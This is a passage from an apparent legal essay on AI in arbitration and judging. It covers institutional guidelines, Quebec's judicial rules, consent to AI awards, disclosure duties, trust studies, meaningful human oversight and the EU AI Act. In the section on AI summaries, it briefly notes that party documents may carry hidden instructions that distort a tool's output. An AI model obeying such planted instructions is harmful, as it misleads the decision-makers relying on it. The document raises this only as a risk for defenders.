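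CIArb takes a stricter line. It advises tribunals not to delegate legal analysis, research, or the application of law to facts where the result could influence a decision. "Delegating" a task is best read here as leaving it entirely to the tool, because CIArb also encourages arbitrators to use AI to improve the quality of their decisions, and tells them to do their own research with AI-generated information "as a supportive tool". A literal reading would rule out almost all useful research, since arbitrators research points that could affect the decision. A losing party may still argue for that reading.

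The *SCC Guide to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm, encourages tribunals to disclose any use of AI in interpreting facts and law "or applying the law to facts". This implies that the institute doesn't consider such uses forbidden. Under the guide, the arbitrator in the example could go ahead and would be encouraged to tell the parties, while CIArb's wording would give her reason to hesitate.

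None of the five uses examples to settle where the boundary lies. SVAMC's draft *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration* (2023), published for comment, included a section of compliant and non-compliant uses, but the final version dropped it. CIArb's template procedural order defines "High Risk AI Use" to include any use that could bring "a non-human influence on the award", then leaves one blank for the tribunal to list such uses and another for uses it considers safe. Tribunals therefore have to set the boundary themselves in each case. If a tribunal fills in those blanks at the start, the parties will at least know where the boundary is.

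### Limits for judges in Canada

Canadian courts have had to answer the same question for judges, and their answer became stricter between 2024 and 2026. The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of the country's senior judges, commissioned *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), which sets out principles for judges. Under the guidelines, no judge may delegate decision-making authority "to a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program", however capable. The guidelines also encourage judges to use support, such as asking a clerk about a point of law, having an assistant proofread a draft, or dictating with speech recognition. They describe large language models as powerful tools for research, organising, editing and translation, but give little guidance on how much judges may use them in preparing a judgment.

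Quebec's courts went into much more detail. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, dated 31 August 2026, makes recommendations for judges at every level of the province's courts. The guidelines became more urgent after La Presse reported in March that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist (CFJC Today, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, 2026).

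The Quebec courts advise judges not to use generative AI to analyse facts, weigh evidence, assess credibility, or write any of the analytical reasons. They leave room for a few secondary tasks:

- correcting or translating text the judge has already written, but not draft judgments;
- preparing a chronology from facts the judge has already identified;
- summarising testimony or a document in a strictly descriptive way;
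- finding information in a specific document that the judge supplies.

Even for these, the judge must check everything against the source and must not enter confidential data, draft judgments or notes on a pending case. The courts themselves point out that very little material from deliberations falls outside those categories, so the practical scope is narrow.

The most useful idea in the Quebec text is its distinction between descriptive and normative selection. Descriptive selection means reporting what someone said or wrote, in what order, so that a reader can verify it. Normative selection means determining what is relevant, decisive or credible. A tool may help with descriptive selection, but only the judge may do normative selection. In the announcement, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the chief justices went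 further and declared that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, "même en partie" (even in part).

Part of this strictness may be temporary, since the courts explain that no secure, authorised tool is yet available to judges. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Superior Court tested one arrangement with 22 volunteer judges, about 11 per cent of its bench (Superior Court of Québec, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026). This controlled trial allowed help with research, translation and draft judgments, but excluded decision-making and deliberation (Millán, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, 2025). The general guidelines, by contrast, now advise against submitting draft judgments to AI tools.

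The parties to an arbitration have some power to relax the arbitrator's duty, whereas litigants cannot release a judge from a public duty. But most arbitrations allow no appeal, which is an argument for at least as much caution with arbitrators as with judges.

A judge or arbitrator who avoids chatbots may still work from a memorandum that a chatbot wrote for an assistant. This indirect use is a gap in both systems. Only three of the courts that Canadian Lawyer surveyed said they had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI.

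### Five hard cases

An arbitrator who reads an AI summary instead of the record has probably delegated something essential, even if the summary is accurate. Nobody reads every page of a file with twenty thousand exhibits, and arbitrators mostly read what the parties cite. If a claimant leaves out an awkward email, the respondent can point to it, but nobody can correct a summary that only the arbitrator sees. CIArb raises this risk, noting that arbitrators must address all the parties' arguments and exhibits, "rather than a limited selection determined by an AI Tool." The Cour supérieure du Québec also warns that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions that distort a tool's output. Using a summary to find passages, which the arbitrator then reads, is much easier to defend.

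A list of issues can determine what the tribunal decides, even though drafting it looks like an administrative task. If an AI tool merges two defences into one, or treats a jurisdictional objection as background, the award may never address the lost defence or the objection. This is normative selection in the Quebec sense. Arbitrators can easily correct such errors by sending the draft list to both parties and asking what is missing, an option that judges writing alone may not have. Once the parties have corrected the list, it matters much less who wrote the first version.

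Opinions differ most about using AI to draft the reasons after the arbitrator has decided. The Hague court's approach would probably allow this, since the tribunal made the substantive decisions itself. The Quebec guidelines advise judges against it, because the reasons are themselves part of judging. A model told to explain why the claimant wins will do so as fluently as it would explain why the claimant loses, so a readable draft is no evidence that the decision holds up. A human secretary, by contrast, might report that the argument on causation does not work. Arbitrators can reduce the problem by writing down their finding on each issue, with the reasons and supporting evidence, before asking for a draft. Without such notes, arbitrators who believe they have decided may have little more than a leaning towards one side.

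A draft written before the arbitrator has decided is riskier, because the arbitrator then begins from somebody else's answer. In an optional checklist attached to their guidelines, the Quebec courts ask whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using the output as the starting point for the reasons, and kept a record of that earlier analysis. An arbitrator who starts from an AI draft would have to answer no to all three questions. Yet some institutions build their procedures around starting with an AI draft, and defend this on the ground that a qualified human reviews the draft and can reject it. Whether such a review restores the arbitrator's own judgment depends largely on how well people notice errors in a finished draft, which is a question for experiments rather than legal argument.

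An AI second opinion is the easiest of these cases to defend, provided that the arbitrator has already reached her own provisional decision. She might then ask a secure tool for the best arguments against it. *P v Q* suggests that merely asking for a view is no breach. If an objection changes her mind, the decision is still hers, as it would be if a co-arbitrator had raised it. But if the tool produces an argument that neither party made, she should either put it to both sides or leave it out, because they have had no chance to respond. The Quebec courts similarly advise judges against using AI to obtain outside information that could influence the decision when the parties have not been able to debate it.

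### Whether parties may agree to an AI decision

Most of the reasons for the personal mandate protect the parties, and people can often give up protections that exist for their own benefit. Two companies that would rather have a program settle an invoice dispute in an afternoon could fairly ask why the law should insist on a human. This party-autonomy objection has some support in the New York Convention. Mondaq notes an argument that nobody should be able to object to the tribunal's composition if the agreement expressly provided for an AI arbitrator. The award could still be unenforceable on public policy grounds in countries that require arbitrators to be natural persons.

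For the United States, the most detailed case against fully automated awards comes from the Boston lawyer David Evans. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, accepts that parties can make a binding contract to follow a program's decision. His claim is that the result is not an arbitral award, so courts cannot confirm it under the Federal Arbitration Act. The argument runs as follows:

1. Courts must give the words of a statute their ordinary meaning at the time of enactment. The Supreme Court read the Act itself this way in *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019).
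2. In 1925 an "arbitrator" was a human being.
3. The grounds for vacating an award include corruption, partiality and misbehaviour, which only make sense for a human decision-maker.
4. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to those grounds by contract. Evans infers that they cannot widen the meaning of "arbitrator" either.

He compares an AI decision to a coin toss or an astrologer's advice. Parties could agree by contract to accept any of these, but none would be arbitration. The winner would presumably have to sue for breach of contract and could not use the Act's quicker confirmation procedure. Evans adds a constitutional concern that, if the grounds for review cannot sensibly apply to software, courts would be turning its output into binding judgments with no real check.

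Evans reports that other scholars disagree with all or part of his argument. Imre Szalai argues that the Act's drafters wanted a flexible, efficient system built on the parties' choices, and that this is broad enough to include AI. Evans replies that a statute's general purpose cannot override its words. Dimitrios Ioannidis finds nothing in the federal law that prohibits an AI arbitrator. David Horton agrees with Evans that the Act covers only decisions by a person, but concludes that each state may then decide whether to allow robot arbitration.

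His reading of the 1925 text is plausible, since nobody at the time could have meant software. But for the same reason, we can infer little from the word about what Congress would have thought of software. His inference from *Hall Street* is weaker, because that case was about how courts review awards, whereas section 5 of the same Act requires courts to follow whatever method of appointment the parties agreed on. His point about the grounds for vacating an award is harder to answer. A party who tampers with a program's instructions has surely obtained the award by fraud, but it is unclear how a court would decide whether a language model was "evidently partial".

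Evans accepts AI assistance, including AI drafts, as long as a human arbitrator exercises genuine independent judgment over the substance. He considers the AAA's AI arbitrator acceptable because human arbitrators review its drafts and can change or reject them. The parties have also agreed to that procedure. Quebec's courts are stricter with judges, who are not supposed to start from an AI draft of their reasons.

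Evans thinks Congress should change the law if the public wants decisions made with no human involved. He would require specific, informed consent to a decision by a program, and would not accept a clause in a standard-form contract as consent. This condition addresses the weakest point of the autonomy argument. Two companies with lawyers may have chosen an automated decision, but a customer who clicked "I agree" to a phone contract usually has not.

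## Disclosing the use of AI

Parties can agree to an arbitrator's use of AI, or object to it, only if they know about it. Most of the guidelines favour some disclosure by arbitrators, but they differ on how much use should trigger it and whether the parties' lawyers should disclose their use too. Part of the disagreement is over the word "transparency", which people use for different kinds of information.

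### Five kinds of transparency

Suppose a sole arbitrator is deciding a dispute about pumps that arrived late, and she uses an AI tool to summarise six witness statements. She could tell the parties:

1. that she used AI;
2. which tool she used, in which version, and what its supplier does with the data;
3. which task she gave it, here the summary;
4. what she put in and how she checked what came out;
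5. why the summary reads as it does, for instance why it omits a paragraph about a storm at the port.

The parties need to know the tool, the task and the checks for different reasons. The name of the tool helps them judge the risk to confidentiality. On a panel described in *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee, 2026), Michele Sonen of Jus Mundi called data security the more critical point. The task helps them see whether the arbitrator may have delegated any judgment to the tool, and the checks help them estimate whether an error could have gone unnoticed. A statement that the arbitrator "uses AI" serves none of these purposes, because it could refer to correcting spelling or to letting a chatbot decide the case.

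She can supply everything on the list except, probably, the explanation, because of the opacity that CIArb warns about. She could ask the tool why it left out the storm, but its answer would be newly generated text and might not describe what happened. Most arbitrators therefore could not comply with a rule that required them to explain AI output, whereas a rule about checks would only require them to report what they did.

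### Reasons and conflicts of interest

Arbitrators already owe two duties that resemble AI disclosure. The first is the duty to give reasons, which explain at the end of the case why the tribunal decided as it did. AI disclosure instead describes how the arbitrator worked, and it is most useful before she starts. She could give good reasons without mentioning that she used an AI summary, and describing the tool in detail would not make up for inadequate reasons.

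The duty to disclose conflicts of interest is a closer model for disclosing AI use. Arbitrators must reveal relationships that could cast doubt on their independence, such as past work for one of the parties. According to National Law Review's *ICC’s 2026 Arbitration Rules Take Effect* (2026), the ICC has moved two principles from a guidance note into its rules. A prospective arbitrator who is unsure whether to disclose something should disclose it, and a disclosure does not by itself establish a lack of independence.

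Neither principle mentions AI, but the one about the effect of a disclosure would apply well to it. Under it, an arbitrator who reports using a summarising tool would not be admitting that she delegated the decision. Without such an assurance, she has a reason not to disclose. The principle about doubtful cases would work badly for AI, because an arbitrator has a limited number of relationships with the parties but may use dozens of software features in a week. If she resolved every doubt in favour of disclosure, the parties would receive a long list of trivial tools.

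If one of the parties makes the AI tool an arbitrator uses, or she owns a stake in a party that does, she should disclose that under the ordinary rules on conflicts of interest.

### Who must disclose, and what triggers the duty

Besides the SVAMC and CIArb texts, the main sources are the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Guide to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), VIAC's note on AI (2025) and two texts from the AAA-ICDR. The AAA-ICDR's March 2025 guidance is for arbitrators, while its *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR* also address lawyers and cover alternative dispute resolution (ADR) generally, including mediation.

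| Text | Arbitrators | Counsel, experts and witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMC, Guideline 3 | No general duty; case by case | No general duty; case by case |
| CIArb | Encouraged to consult the parties on any AI tool, and should not use it if they disagree | If the tribunal orders it, where use may affect the evidence or the outcome, or delegates an express duty |
| AAA-ICDR guidance, March 2025 | Should disclose generative AI use that materially affects the process or the reasoning | Not covered |
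| AAA-ICDR, AAAi Standards | Should communicate how AI informs their process | Lawyers should explain how they used AI |
| VIAC | May inform the parties, who then get a chance to comment | Tribunal may ask about evidence produced with AI |
| SCC Arbitration Institute | Encouraged to disclose any use in researching and interpreting facts and law, or applying law to facts | No provision on disclosure |

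According to Freshfields' *AI and arbitration*, SVAMC's 2023 draft treated disclosure as appropriate where someone used AI to prepare submissions or expert reports, or where its use might affect the proceedings or their outcome. The proposal met a mixed reaction. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From Draft to Published Version* reports that practitioners debated it at two events during Paris Arbitration Week in March 2024, a month before SVAMC published the final text. The final guideline makes non-disclosure the starting point. Lewis Silkin summarises the reasoning, which is that criteria for disclosure would be hard to write and might create more problems than they solved. SVAMC kept one firm duty in a separate guideline, which bars arbitrators from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties.

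CIArb treats parties and arbitrators differently. Parties have no duty to disclose until the tribunal, after consulting them, orders disclosure and specifies which kinds of AI it covers, when and to whom. The duty then lasts for the whole case unless the tribunal orders otherwise, and the tribunal may draw adverse inferences or adjust costs if a party ignores it. No threshold of importance applies to arbitrators. The text is unclear on whether one party's objection can block a tool, because it refers only to the parties disagreeing. AAA-ICDR's *Should AI Be Unleashed or Restrained in Arbitration?*, a December 2025 article, reads it as giving each party that power.

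Accounts of the AAA-ICDR's own rule differ slightly. Mondaq reports that arbitrators must disclose generative AI use that materially affects the process or the reasoning. AAA-ICDR's *2025 Future Dispute Resolution Conference Report* describes the same guidance as advising arbitrators to disclose, at the outset, any intended use that *could* have such an effect, and to obtain the parties' consent. Under Mondaq's version, an arbitrator could decide whether disclosure is needed after using the tool, once she knows what it contributed. Under the report's version, she would have to consider the possible effects in advance, and the parties could refuse the use. The cautious course is to follow the report's broader version.

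Everything in the table is guidance, though Mondaq thinks the LCIA may add provisions on disclosure to its rules in the current revision.

### Four uses in one case

To see the differences, suppose the arbitrator in the pump dispute uses AI for four tasks. She runs the award through a spelling and grammar tool, asks a legal research tool for judgments on late delivery, has AI summarise the six witness statements, and has a chatbot draft an analysis of who caused the delay. The table shows whether she should tell the parties about each use, under the most natural reading of each text.

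| Text | Spell-checking | Research query | Summary of statements | Drafted analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMC | No | If she relies on anything outside the record | Case by case | Case by case |
| CIArb | Yes, if the checker counts as AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AAA-ICDR guidance | No | Only if it shapes her reasoning | Probably | Yes |
| AAA-ICDR, AAAi Standards | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Yes |
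| VIAC | Her choice | Her choice | Her choice | Her choice |
| SCC Arbitration Institute | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

A rule without a threshold can cover trivial uses of AI such as spell-checking. CIArb defines AI so broadly that a modern grammar checker probably qualifies, and few parties would want an arbitrator to consult them about using one.

It is unclear whether the SCC text covers the research query, because the text applies to "researching and interpreting" facts and law. If both activities are required, it covers a tool that finds judgments and explains what they mean, but not a plain search for them. The phrase comes from the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and according to Mondaq, the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

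Disclosure helps most when an arbitrator uses AI to summarize witness statements. The summary may influence which witness she believes, yet the award need not mention it. Once the parties know about the summary, they can ask her to read the statements in full, or ask to see the summary and correct it.

Disclosing that AI drafted the analysis would not excuse the arbitrator from doing her own, because all of these issuers tell arbitrators to make the decision themselves. The parties might agree to more AI involvement in return for a lower fee. Sarah Reynolds, a lawyer at Kaplan & Grady, said at the AAA's 2025 conference that the parties have to choose that risk and an arbitrator must never accept it for them (reported by AAA-ICDR).

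### Counsel, experts and mediators

If the buyer's lawyer did the same four things, she would have much less to disclose. Lawyers invoke work-product protection, an American doctrine that generally shields material prepared for a dispute from the other side. Many other legal systems protect similar material through privilege or professional secrecy. Prompts are a good example of such material. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to find the weakest point in her client's case would reveal her concerns to the other side if she had to disclose the conversation.

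Privilege is a strong objection to disclosing prompts, but a weak one to disclosing the name of a tool or the task. SVAMC mentions privilege in Guideline 3 for this reason, although, as Freshfields points out, it also lists the tool's name, settings and prompts as details that can help others reproduce an output. CIArb lets arbitrators take confidentiality duties into account when they frame a disclosure order.

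There is also less need for disclosure by counsel. The opponent can look up every citation in a brief, and the tribunal can test an argument without knowing who or what drafted it. England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, took a similar provisional view in February 2026. Lewis Silkin reports that it saw no need for formal rules on AI in written statements of case, provided a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. The AAAi Standards look stricter because AAA-ICDR tells advocates to explain how they used AI, but it concedes in the same document that it has no formal role in advising lawyers on how to serve their clients.

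CIArb exempts private use by the parties but does not define "private". Mondaq suggests that managing documents and budgets would qualify and that drafting a submission might not. Requiring disclosure of use that may affect the outcome does not help much here, because every brief is meant to affect the outcome. A sensible tribunal would probably limit the disclosure duty to evidence. If the buyer's lawyer uses AI to translate the factory's maintenance logs or to select which emails to hand over, the seller cannot easily check the result, because it may not read the original language and never sees the emails that the software left out.

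Expert witnesses should disclose more about their use of AI than lawyers do. Their opinions are evidence, and the tribunal can weigh an opinion only if it knows how the expert reached it. Suppose a buyer's expert asks an AI tool to find comparable factories and estimates lost production from the results. The choice of factories may determine the estimate, so the tribunal needs to know which tool the expert used, and with what data and instructions. The Civil Justice Council proposed that experts should explain any substantive use of AI and name the tool. CIArb suggests that arbitrators may ask the parties to explain how the record led to an AI output when the link between the output and its source material is unclear. Work-product protection is a weak reason for refusing to answer such questions, because an expert is supposed to give an independent opinion and defend it under questioning.

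Fact witnesses give evidence of what they remember, and AI can damage that evidence by supplying better phrasing or extra detail. The Civil Justice Council proposed that trial witness statements include a declaration that nobody used AI to generate the content. Lewis Silkin considers the Council's proposals on witnesses and experts more specific than anything in the arbitral guidelines so far. CIArb does allow a tribunal to extend a disclosure order to factual witnesses.

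Mediators need separate treatment from arbitrators. A mediator helps the parties negotiate a settlement but cannot impose one, so there is no decision to delegate and no award for a court to cancel, and an unhappy party can walk out. However, each party may tell the mediator things in confidence. In separate private meetings, the seller may admit that it would pay 400,000 to settle, and the buyer that it would accept 300,000. If the mediator types both figures into a chatbot and asks for a fair proposal, the parties have a stronger interest in knowing than in most arbitral uses of AI. They would want to know which tool received the figures, and whether the proposal came from the mediator's sense of the negotiation or from the software.

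Most of the guidelines were written for arbitration and give mediators little direct help. The AAAi Standards are an exception because their term "neutrals" includes mediators. AAA-ICDR asks neutrals to communicate how AI informs their process. The best practice for mediators is probably to ask permission before entering anything a party said in private into an AI tool.

### Arguments for and against a duty

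The main argument for disclosure by arbitrators is that parties cannot exercise a right to object to AI use they do not know about. A party may have good grounds to object, such as a contract with a customer that forbids uploading the customer's data to outside servers. The SCC Arbitration Institute adds that disclosure may help protect the right to be heard and keep a tribunal within its mandate.

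Equal treatment is another reason for disclosure, though it applies mainly to the parties' use of AI. Sarah Chojecki of ArbTech, a forum on technology in arbitration, asked the AAA conference what happens when one side has all the technology and the other has none. Disclosure lets the tribunal notice the imbalance and partly compensate for it, for instance by allowing more time to reply to an AI-assisted review of half a million documents.

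Early disclosure also raises disputes while the tribunal can still resolve them cheaply. If the arbitrator names her summarising tool at the first procedural meeting, a party can object and she can stop using it. If the losing party finds out after the award, it may ask a court to set the whole award aside. Disclosure also protects the winner because, under Article 4 of the Model Law, a party that knows of certain procedural defects and carries on without objecting promptly loses the right to complain. The rule covers only requirements that the parties were free to change, so it would not protect an award in which the arbitrator had decided nothing herself.

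Disclosure would also produce better information about actual practice, which Ciarb's *From Algorithms to Awards* calls impossible to measure at present.

Opponents of disclosure rules first object that it is unclear which uses of AI must be disclosed. Mondaq's *Practical Realities Of AI In International IP Arbitration* lists four places where the relevant definition of AI might be found: the governing law, the institution's rules, an order in the case, and the law of the country of enforcement. These definitions may differ. Words such as "materially" also create uncertainty, because an arbitrator may not know whether an AI summary changed her mind. VIAC partly addresses these problems by having the arbitrators and parties agree at the start which tools its note covers.

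Another worry is that parties will object for tactical reasons. A respondent who expects to lose often benefits from delay. If the tribunal must invite comments on each tool, such a party can contest every one, and Mondaq warns of satellite disputes about AI that add cost and time. An effective veto would also let it block, without giving a reason, a tool that would have saved the claimant money. The right to comment is much easier to defend than a veto, because a tribunal that has heard the objection can still go ahead and explain why, as it does with most procedural questions.

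Disclosure can also intrude on deliberations. An arbitrator who asks an AI for a second opinion on a provisional decision would reveal that decision if she had to disclose the prompt. So she should tell the parties which AI tools she used, for which tasks, and how she checked the output, but not disclose prompts that show her thinking.

AI is now part of ordinary software, which makes a duty to disclose its use hard to define, just as it does a ban. If tribunals had to disclose every use, they would soon adopt a standard paragraph saying that the tribunal "may use AI tools", and parties would learn to ignore it. The panellists at the AAA conference tried to avoid this by distinguishing productivity tools from tools that influence judgment. This distinction works for spell-checking, but a summarising tool belongs to both groups.

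These objections are convincing against a duty to disclose every use of AI, but much weaker against a narrower duty for arbitrators to give early notice when they want AI to summarise evidence, analyse the issues or draft reasons. Oliver Armas of Hogan Lovells told the panel that his tribunals' procedural orders already specify what participants must and must not disclose. Sonen supported disclosure by tribunals but was wary of a mandatory institutional rule and preferred model clauses. Alexander Fenner, a regional counsel at Boeing and the only client quoted, saw little benefit in a tribunal using AI without telling the parties (Saluja and Chatterjee).

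Even the narrower duty has a weakness. Undisclosed use of AI is hard to prove, so the burden falls mostly on honest arbitrators, who may also damage their reputations by disclosing.

### Whether disclosure lowers trust

The best-known evidence that disclosing AI use can reduce trust is *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann. It reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, investors and legal analysts. In the basic design, participants judged a person or organisation doing some piece of work. Some learned that AI had been used and others did not, and the researchers compared how much the groups trusted the person or organisation.

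Trust was lower after disclosure in every experiment. It fell by 16 per cent for a professor who disclosed using AI for grading, by 18 per cent for a company that disclosed using it in advertising, and by 20 per cent for a graphic designer who disclosed using it. On a seven-point scale, a 16 per cent fall is roughly a drop from 5.0 to 4.2, which is noticeable but not drastic.

In follow-up tests, the loss of trust persisted however the disclosure was worded and whether it was voluntary or mandatory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect mainly to legitimacy, meaning that people saw AI-assisted work as a departure from the proper way to do the job.

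Other experiments found a similar penalty, though not in every condition. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people expected colleagues to think less of them for using AI at work, and that colleagues did. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2019), participants distrusted Airbnb hosts whose profiles they thought were AI-written only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. If the same holds for arbitrators, one who discloses alone would lose more trust than one whose colleagues all disclose, which favours a common rule. But Schilke and Reimann's result for mandatory disclosure suggests that a rule would not remove the penalty altogether.

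These findings apply only partly to arbitration. Participants mostly judged strangers in short scenarios and had little at stake. Parties to an arbitration usually choose an arbitrator for her record, and they have lawyers who can ask what a disclosure means. Parties can also refuse before she uses the tool, whereas participants in the basic experiments could not prevent the AI use they were reacting to. A chance to refuse might soften the reaction or, by drawing attention to the risk, make it worse.

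The legitimacy explanation probably carries over. Most respondents to the Queen Mary survey objected to arbitrators drafting reasons with AI, so an arbitrator who disclosed that use would be admitting to breaking an existing norm. Arbitrators also depend on future appointments, and a small loss of trust could matter to someone competing with three others for a case. This gives them a motive to stay silent, which they may weigh against the larger loss of trust if somebody finds out. Losing trust would harm a mediator more immediately, because parties who trust her less will tell her less.

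The trust penalty is still a poor argument for secrecy. If parties trust an arbitrator less after learning that a chatbot drafted her analysis, they may be responding sensibly to new information. The finding is more troubling for harmless uses such as proofreading, where disclosure could reduce trust in an arbitrator without giving the parties any information they need.

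## The difference between meaningful and nominal oversight

Even if an arbitrator truthfully discloses that she reviewed an AI summary, the parties will not know whether her review could have changed anything. She may have compared the summary with every witness statement, or only skimmed it. Lawyers often ask for a "human in the loop", but that requirement is met if a person takes part anywhere in the process.

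Meaningful oversight is review by a person who has the knowledge, information, time and authority to reject the AI's output, and who uses them. Oversight is nominal when it is formally in place but the reviewer could not have changed the output or did not test it.

### Six conditions

To tell the two apart, an outsider can ask whether the reviewer:

1. knows the case and the tool's limits;
2. has the record as well as the output;
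3. has enough time to compare them;
4. may reject the output without a penalty;
5. forms a view of her own;
6. answers for the result.

Removing the conditions one at a time shows what each contributes. Suppose an AI tool drafts an award against the seller in the pump dispute. The contract excuses delays caused by bad weather, but the draft does not mention a storm that one witness said closed the port.

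Meaningful oversight requires knowledge of both the tool and the case. Suppose a seller relies on a storm in its defence, and an AI tool reports "no evidence of bad weather" because the witness statement describing the storm was a scanned image that it could not read. An arbitrator who knows that the tool can miss scanned documents will look for unread files. One who does not will take the report as a finding about the whole record. An employee of the arbitral institution who spot-checks drafts but did not attend the hearing will not know that the storm was the seller's main defence.

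The arbitrator can find contradictions and bad arithmetic by reading the draft alone. She needs the record to notice that the draft omits the storm, because nothing in the text shows that it is missing.

Access to the record does little for oversight if the arbitrator has no time to read it. A 60-page draft contains perhaps 24,000 words, which would take her more than an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute, before she looks at any exhibits.

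Meaningful oversight requires that an arbitrator be free in practice to reject an AI draft. If her fixed fee covers approving the draft but not thirty hours of rewriting, or if she can approve it with one click but must justify every departure in writing, she has full formal authority to reject it but a strong reason not to.

An arbitrator who reads an AI draft before thinking about the case will tend to check it for errors instead of deciding who should win. Many disputed points have more than one defensible resolution, so she may find nothing wrong with a draft that differs from what she would have decided herself. For example, she might have chosen a discount rate of 8 per cent for the buyer's lost profits, but if she approves the draft's 12 per cent because it seems reasonable, nobody the parties appointed has chosen the rate.

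A reviewer has less reason to use her knowledge and time if her name appears nowhere or she can blame the software. Many countries protect arbitrators from being sued over their mistakes, so an arbitrator takes responsibility mostly by signing the award, defending its reasons as her own and risking future appointments.

Outsiders can check most of these conditions from ordinary evidence such as fee terms, file access and the time between draft and signature. It is much harder to check whether the arbitrator formed her own view, since the only good evidence is something she wrote before she saw the draft.

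### Testing the conditions on four arbitrators

An arbitrator who reads only the draft, however attentively, does not exercise meaningful oversight, because she has not consulted the record. That changes if she has already read the file. In a small documents-only case with thirty pages of evidence, she may remember the storm and notice at once that the draft omits it.

Another arbitrator looks up every citation and finds that each case exists and contains the quoted words. She has met the standard that the appeals court set for lawyers in *United States v. Farris*. Heep and colleagues quote the judges as saying that lawyers must "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation". But an opponent and a judge can challenge the reasoning in a lawyer's brief, while usually nobody reviews an award on the merits. The draft might reason that the seller accepted the risk of delay because it knew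 storms were common. That step needs no citation, so every authority in the draft can be genuine while the conclusion is wrong. Her oversight of the decision was therefore nominal, even though her check of the citations was meaningful.

The third arbitrator studies the record, decides, and then reads an AI draft of the award. Her oversight is normally meaningful, provided she compares the draft with her own findings. Otherwise she may approve a draft that reaches her result for different reasons, and the award will then contain reasons that did not persuade anyone.

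A correct award does not prove that the arbitrator exercised meaningful oversight. Suppose that an AI tool drafts awards and gets 95 cases out of 100 right. An arbitrator who signs every draft unread will issue 95 correct awards and 5 wrong ones. A careful colleague will also issue the 95 correct awards, and may catch four of the five bad drafts. Nobody who looks at one of the 95 correct awards could tell which arbitrator had signed it. The test of oversight is what the arbitrator would have done if the draft had been wrong, and the one who signs unread would have signed it anyway. A wrong award also does not prove that nobody reviewed the draft, since careful arbitrators sometimes make mistakes.

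### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act permits "high-risk" AI systems subject to requirements including documentation, testing and human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution.

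The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) remove most of the doubt about whether the high-risk category covers AI used in arbitration. The Commission names arbitration as a form of alternative dispute resolution (ADR) and limits the category to procedures whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. An award has such effects, but a mediated settlement usually does not. The Commission also reads the "and" between interpreting and applying the law as "or", so the category covers a tool that helps with either, although the passages on ADR use "and" in one place and "or" in another. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

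The Commission wrote its examples for judges and expects ADR bodies to draw on them.

| Tool | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts a decision or its reasons | High-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Summarises or selects the key arguments from a hearing transcript | Possibly high-risk |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions it missed | Exempt |
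| Proofreads a judge's text without changing the content | Exempt, if covered at all |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not covered |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not covered |

The last row is the least convincing. The Commission assumes that a tool can reconstruct events from the evidence without evaluating it, but a chronology of a long dispute has to leave things out, and the person or tool that writes it has to judge what to omit.

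The exemptions come from Article 6(3). A provider, meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, can exempt a listed system that only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a completed human activity;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
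- prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for an exemption. The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly. Software that sorts exhibits by type may qualify, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably does not.

Adding a human reviewer does not remove the high-risk label, because the European Commission classifies a system by its purpose and treats oversight as a duty that follows from the label. A supplier of award-drafting software therefore cannot avoid the Act by requiring an arbitrator to approve every draft. The Commission comes closest to defining good review in its discussion of pattern detection, where it wants the review to be "meaningful and comprehensive" and to cover what the human originally considered as well as the system's result. In arbitration, that comes very close to requiring the arbitrator to review the record as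 well as the system's output.

Article 14 contains the oversight duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), interpret the output correctly and decide to disregard it. These requirements mostly concern how providers design and supply a system. They make good review possible, but an arbitrator could still sign whatever a compliant tool produced. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that a focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In arbitration, the context includes deadlines and fees, which providers do not control.

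### Whether an arbitrator is a "deployer"

The Act also puts duties on deployers, who use AI systems under their own authority for professional purposes. Katajoki's *Arbitrator as a deployer of an AI system* (2024) concludes that arbitrators who use AI in Finnish commercial arbitrations are deployers. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) says the same of arbitrators generally. The definition is hard to read otherwise, because it excludes only personal, non-professional use.

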